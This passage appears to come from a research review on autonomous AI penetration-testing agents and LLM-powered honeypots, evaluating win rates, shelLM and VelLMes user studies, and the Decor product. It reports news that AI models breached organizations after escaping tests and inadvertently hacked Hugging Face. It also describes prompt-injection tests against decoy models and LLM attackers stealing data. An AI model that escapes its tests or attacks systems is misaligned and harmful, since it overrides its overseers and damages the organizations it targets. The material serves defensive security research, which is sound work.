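|---|---|---|
| Random | no training | 6.0% |
| Deep Q-network, one memory | 25.2% (single network) | 2.1% |
| Deep Q-network, two memories | 35.4% (single network) | 2.5% or 3.1% |
| Double deep Q-network with text encoder | 100% or 0% | 0% |
| Reptile | no stable improvement | 2.8% |
| MAML | 35–42% | 40.0% |
| Role-based Q-learning | 95% in four of five runs | 65.5% |
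| LLM with small action models | 52.2% | 51.6% |
| ReAct with gpt-oss-120b | no training | 95.1% |

(Where the table has two figures joined by "or", the paper gives both in different places.)

The double deep Q-network shows how changing a network's addresses can confuse an agent. It used a language model to turn the text describing the game's state into a list of numbers, and a second neural network to choose a move from those numbers. When the researchers plotted the numbers for one computer network under four address ranges, the numbers formed four separate clusters. Situations that called for the same move looked unrelated to the agent, and it won nothing on the new network. It is unclear whether the agent ever learned to win, because the results section reports a 100% win rate on all five training networks and a later section reports zero.

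This explanation fits the simpler deep Q-networks less well. They chose moves using 12 hand-made features, such as the number of services a host ran. None of these features included addresses, so renumbering alone should hardly have changed their input. Their higher scores come from agents trained and tested on a single network, so the fall may partly reflect the difficulty of learning from five networks in turn. The agents also made random moves in training, which may have freed them from loops they could not escape in the test.

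### Roles, practice and language models

The role-based agent, which the researchers call conceptual, replaces each machine's address with a description, such as "a host with port 22 open". The agent does ordinary Q-learning on these descriptions, and a translator turns its choice back into an action on a specific machine. If two machines fit the same description, the translator usually picks one at random, which can waste moves. This agent won 65.5% of its games on the new network, the best result of any agent trained by reinforcement learning. But that is well below the 95% it reached in most training runs, and it needed 331,000 episodes of training.

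MAML and Reptile are meta-learning methods, which look for a starting point from which an agent can adapt to a new task with a few updates. MAML practiced on the new network for 150 episodes before its test and then won 40% of the time. That was about as often as in training, so it did adapt, but its performance was mediocre. Reptile, which needs less computation, did worse than random moves. Practicing like this is hard to justify in a real intrusion, because each practice episode is itself an attack that the victim might notice.

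The LLM had no such preparation. The researchers used the ReAct design from 2023 with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and gave it a list of the last ten actions. The agent won 250 of 263 games on the new network, taking about 28 moves per win. So an open model could win reliably without being trained for the game, though it has about 17 times as many parameters as Hackphyr and needs correspondingly more hardware.

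Even the LLM's performance may depend on a network's addresses. When the researchers collected the LLM's games on the other five networks to train another agent, the LLM won between 142 and 199 games on each. If it played the same number of games on each, its win rate varied a lot between networks that differed only in their addresses, and the sixth network may have been one of the easier ones.

That other agent was meant to reduce the cost. It still used gpt-oss-120b to analyze the situation, but much smaller models, trained on the ReAct agent's moves, chose each action and filled in its details. Its win rate barely changed on the new network but was only a little over half the ReAct agent's.

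ReAct makes two LLM calls per move, so its average game of 31 moves takes about 62 calls with long prompts. The researchers rate its cost as high and that of the deep Q-networks as low, but they don't measure cost in money or computing time. Lost games take many more calls. Twelve of the 13 losses came after 96 moves on average, when repeated invalid actions had used up the agent's allowance. Lost games also contained more repetition, as they did with Hackphyr.

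The researchers concede that they compared complete designs under unequal conditions. The LLM had learned from a huge amount of text before the game began, while the role-based agent had its own reward scheme and hand-written rules that removed pointless moves. MAML could practice on the test network, and the double deep Q-network received the full list of actions in advance. The ranking is therefore more useful for choosing a finished agent for an unfamiliar network than for judging which learning method is best. It also covers only one new set of addresses in one network layout, and none of the agents had to avoid a defender.

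## Language-model decoys and Garcia's view of attack and defense, 2023 to 2026

ARACNE's first target, shelLM, is a decoy in which an LLM imitates a Linux computer. Muris Sladić, a doctoral student at CTU, developed it with Veronica Valeros, Carlos Catania and Garcia in 2023, the same year the group built its first LLM attackers. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots that use LLMs, shelLM was the first such honeypot built, although other researchers had shown in December 2022 that ChatGPT could handle various honeypot tasks.

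### How shelLM imitates a computer

A shell is the program that reads typed commands and prints the results. Sladić, Valeros and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM in the Shell* that most decoy shells are predictable because they use generic files and fixed answers. Cowrie, a popular decoy shell, follows a configuration file. Defenders can use a real computer as bait instead, but an attacker may break out of it and misuse it. The paper's decoy, shelLM, runs none of the attacker's commands and uses an LLM to write what a real computer might have printed.

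When an attacker logs in over SSH, shelLM sends OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a long set of instructions that describe how a Linux shell behaves, give examples, and tell the model to reason step by step and never reveal what it is. For each command, shelLM builds a new prompt from these instructions, the session history so far, and the command. It shows the model's answer to the attacker and adds it to the history.

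If an attacker creates a file called notes.txt and later lists the folder, the model can include the file only because the earlier command is still in the prompt, since the file isn't on any disk. shelLM saves the history when the attacker leaves and reloads it when the same username connects from the same address, so the file should still be there the next day. An attacker who returns from another address starts without that history and might find different files.

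The researchers set the temperature to 0 so the same command would usually get the same answer. Ordinary code handles a few things the model can't, such as printing "ping" output one line at a time, with pauses, as a real network test would.

### Delay, cost and contradiction

Each answer takes time to generate, and a slow shell may look suspicious. Sladić and colleagues considered slowness weak evidence of a decoy, since some real devices are slow too. Delay was still a problem two years later, when Malhotra (2025) tested 13 models as decoy shells in *LLMHoney*. The most reliable models averaged about three seconds per answer, and smaller models often gave wrong answers or stopped responding like a shell.

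Most of the cost comes from repeatedly resending the session history. A session that filled the model's limit of 16,000 tokens cost about $0.70, of which $0.658 was for input. At $0.003 per 1,000 input tokens, that is about 219,000 tokens, or nearly 14 times the length of the session. The tests cost about $0.75 an hour, which is affordable for a decoy inside a private network, where there should be few visitors. But an attacker could run up the bill on purpose, so the researchers recommend a spending limit.

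A long history also leads to contradictions. Sladić and colleagues found that system files sometimes disagreed with each other, and they cited other researchers' evidence that models use information in the middle of a long prompt less well. When the history reached the limit, shelLM deleted it and started again from the instructions, so anything the attacker had created was lost.

### The first user test

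Twelve people tested shelLM in 2023, entering 226 commands, 76 of them distinct. They knew it was a honeypot and were asked to say whether each answer gave it away. Three Linux security experts then checked the answers.

The paper's headline result is a "true negative rate" of 0.90, which the introduction describes as 90% of answers looking right. That description is too generous because the rate covers only the 184 answers that the experts found realistic, of which the testers accepted 167, or 91%. The experts found the other 42 answers faulty, and the testers spotted 41 of them. The testers therefore accepted 168 of all 226 answers, or 74%.

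shelLM made a mistake about once every five commands, and testers looking for mistakes almost always noticed. For example, a command that lists logged-in users produced a syntax error. The testers were also sometimes too suspicious. One objected to a missing settings file that many real devices also lack.

(The paper names one tester, participant 9, as the person for whom shelLM was least convincing. The figures for the individual testers add up only if the opposite is true, and participant 9 is the one who overlooked a faulty answer.)

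### VelLMes adds a database, a mailbox and a printer

*VelLMes* (Sladić, Valeros and colleagues, 2025) combines an improved shelLM with three more decoys: a MySQL database that appears to belong to an IT company, a mail server using POP3 (a protocol for collecting email), and a web server that poses as a printer's control page. Each decoy has its own instructions for the model. The database instructions, for instance, forbid it to write in sentences and repeatedly tell it not to invent generic names.

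The improved shelLM uses a version of GPT-3.5 that the team fine-tuned for the task. Fine-tuning made the instructions much shorter, so the model had less to forget. The program also has to check for commands such as "exit", because an LLM keeps answering as long as it receives input.

The team wrote 10 tests for each new decoy and 12 for the shell. A test might check that an answer contained an expected piece of text, had a plausible length or agreed with an earlier answer. The table shows how many tests were passed when the team ran them all in one session, then when it started a new session for each test.

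| Decoy | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux shell (12 tests) | 7 / 7 | 12 / 10 | 11 / 12 |
| MySQL database (10 tests) | 10 / 7 | 10 / 8 | not tested |
| POP3 mail server (10 tests) | 8 / 8 | 5 / 5 | not tested |
| Web server (10 tests) | 7 / 5 | 9 / 4 | not tested |

When GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning acted as a shell, it failed mostly on tests for prompt injection, in which a visitor types something meant for the model instead of the shell, such as a request to drop its role. Fine-tuning largely fixed this. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 as a mail server, even though it is the stronger model. Passing these tests shows that a decoy can avoid certain obvious mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the decoy fools anyone.

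### Eighty-nine people and a crypto key

To find out, the team ran an experiment in a university computer security class that also had online students around the world. The 89 participants had to steal the secret key of a cryptocurrency wallet without being caught. The team randomly assigned each of them either shelLM or a real Ubuntu Linux system. Participants knew that the system might be a honeypot, but not that an LLM might be running it.

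| System | Participants | Thought it was real | Thought it was a honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|
| shelLM | 43 | 13 (30%) | 30 (70%) |
| Real Ubuntu | 46 | 16 (35%) | 30 (65%) |

The 30% reported in the abstract as deceived is hard to interpret without the second row, which shows that most people took even the real computer for a trap. One complained that it had "many files with juicy names", and another that the task was too easy. Only 46 of the 89 participants identified their system correctly, about as many as would be expected by chance.

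This is a better result for shelLM than the 30% suggests, but it doesn't show that the decoy is as convincing as a real computer. With groups this small, the real system's true lead could be as large as 24 percentage points. The warning about honeypots may also have hidden a difference by making everyone suspicious. Sladić and colleagues think that without this bias about half of the participants would have believed the system they were given was real, and that the share would have been higher for Ubuntu because some of shelLM's answers were obviously wrong. Participants noticed, for example, that some commands worked only some of the time.

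### Five days on the open internet

In February 2025 the team put ten copies of shelLM on cloud servers in Frankfurt for five days. An attacker had to guess the username "admin" and the password "admin" to get in. The decoys received 2,825 sessions, but the researchers found only 151 fit for analysis. The decoys accept only interactive logins, in which the visitor opens a shell instead of sending a single command from outside.

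Programs accounted for 150 of them:

- In 21 sessions, a variant of Mirai, a well-known botnet, sent a batch of commands to download and run a file.
- In 46, a program aimed at Oracle systems tried to change a password and left.
- In 83, a program copied a file to the server and left.

The remaining visitor was a person, who ran seven commands to look around. shelLM answered six correctly. The researchers report that it answered 98.9% of 276 commands correctly, but that total excludes these seven. Including them lowers the figure only to 98.6%.

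That is far better than the 81% of answers the experts found realistic in 2023. Fine-tuning may have helped, but the task was also easier because the visitors mostly repeated the same few commands, while the 2023 testers were trying to catch shelLM in a mistake. The five days therefore show that shelLM copes with routine automated attacks, which simpler honeypots also record, but they provide very little evidence about its effect on people.

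### From single decoys to Decor

Sladić and Garcia have since turned the decoys into Decor, a system for companies. Czech Technical University in Prague (2026) described it that July in an article taken from the Czech news site Novinky.cz. Decor imitates a company's computer environment so that intruders believe they have broken into the real one. The defenders can then watch them and collect evidence while the company's data stays out of reach.

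Sladić said the project was a response to attackers who obtain an employee's login details. Such an intruder looks like the employee and is therefore hard for traditional security systems to detect. Decoys suit this case well because even an intruder with a valid password stands out by opening a fake database.

Decor won a CTU program for research projects that might become companies. In July 2026 the team was finishing a first usable version and talking to potential customers about trials. Sladić said the technology worked and that the team had tested it in the laboratory and in a "limited real-world environment", but the article gives no results. He considered trust the biggest challenge, because companies want to be sure a new security product won't add its own risk, which is a reasonable worry about a system that encourages attackers to stay.

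### Garcia's public position

Garcia made the case for Decor in the same article. He said AI greatly strengthens both attackers and defenders. He argued that attacks are faster and more sophisticated than ever and that human teams alone can't react quickly enough to everything that happens in a network, so "AI must be part of the defense". He also said that time can determine whether an attack ends as a minor incident or costs millions, and that keeping an attacker busy in a decoy for two or three hours could prevent a large data leak.

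He had written about the subject before, in "The AI Question in Cybersecurity", an essay that came fifth in a competition. The deadline for entries was January 2, 2025, according to the Munich Security Conference's *MSC announces AI-Cybersecurity Essay Prize Competition*. Czech Technical University in Prague's *Sebastian Garcia wins 5th place in AI cybersecurity essay competition* summarizes the essay as urging Europe to invest in a diversity of AI, update cybersecurity teaching, and make policies that treat AI as both an asset and a challenge.

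Both texts say that AI helps attackers and defenders. Only the 2026 article emphasizes speed and delay, but the essay was written for a competition seeking recommendations for policymakers, while the article was about a product whose developers were looking for customers. These different purposes probably explain the shift better than a change of mind does. Garcia's stake in Decor is also a reason to check the 2026 claims against other people's evidence.

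### Are human defenders too slow?

Events in 2026 support Garcia's view of the attackers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this. In August, Crellin (2026) reported in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* that AI models had breached several organizations after escaping from tests, and that more than 100 companies expected AI-enabled attacks to become far more common within months.

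It is harder to say which side gains more. As *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes, scholars argued for decades before LLMs about whether computer networks favor the attacker, and they seem to lean toward yes. In a 2025 contest where AI agents both attacked and defended, the attackers had no significant advantage once the defenders had to keep their services running. That condition matters because a defender could otherwise stop any attack by switching everything off, which no company can do in practice.

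Garcia's conclusion that defenders need AI follows from his premises only if "AI" includes fairly simple automation. If people are too slow, something automatic has to act before they do, but it need not be an LLM. NetSecGame's rule-based defender halved GPT-4's win rate in the larger network, and Slips can block an address without using an LLM. The argument for LLMs is stronger for decoys, because a decoy has to produce believable answers to commands that nobody foresaw. Stratosphere Lab's *Generative LLM Defending Honeypots Project* goes beyond decoys to include research on defensive agents that act on their own.

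### Can decoys hold an AI attacker?

Decoys now have to fool language models as well as human attackers like those in the VelLMes experiment. *Perry* (2025), a framework for experiments with cyber deception, includes a small test with an attacker based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The attacker stole data in two of ten trials without decoys, and in none of the ten trials against each of three decoy arrangements.

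The theft results alone are weak evidence, because an attacker that succeeds one time in five will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time. It is more convincing that around 90% of the attacker's commands went to decoys, which is the kind of delay Garcia hopes for. ARACNE also pursued its goals inside shelLM, where there was nothing real to steal.

However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model, and attackers can adapt. *Rouxii* (2026) calls it "far less clear" that deception works against AI agents than against people, and studies an AI attacker designed to recognize honeypots and then attack them. Such an attacker is a particular problem for decoys run by an LLM. A person might blame a three-second pause on a slow machine, but a program can time every answer and compare the delay with that of a real system. Perry's result should therefore count as evidence about attackers that assume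 a network is real.

Garcia's group has not yet published evidence that a decoy can hold an attacker for two or three hours. The 2023 testers stayed for 35 minutes on average and 55 at most, and they had been asked to look around. At their pace, shelLM's history would have filled up after about an hour, and the fake computer would then have lost its record of everything the attacker had done. Newer models accept much longer histories. Even with the whole history sent again at every command, a three-hour session would have cost only about $10 at 2023 prices, far less than a serious data leak would. The difficulty is keeping the answers consistent for that long, especially if the attacker is checking them.
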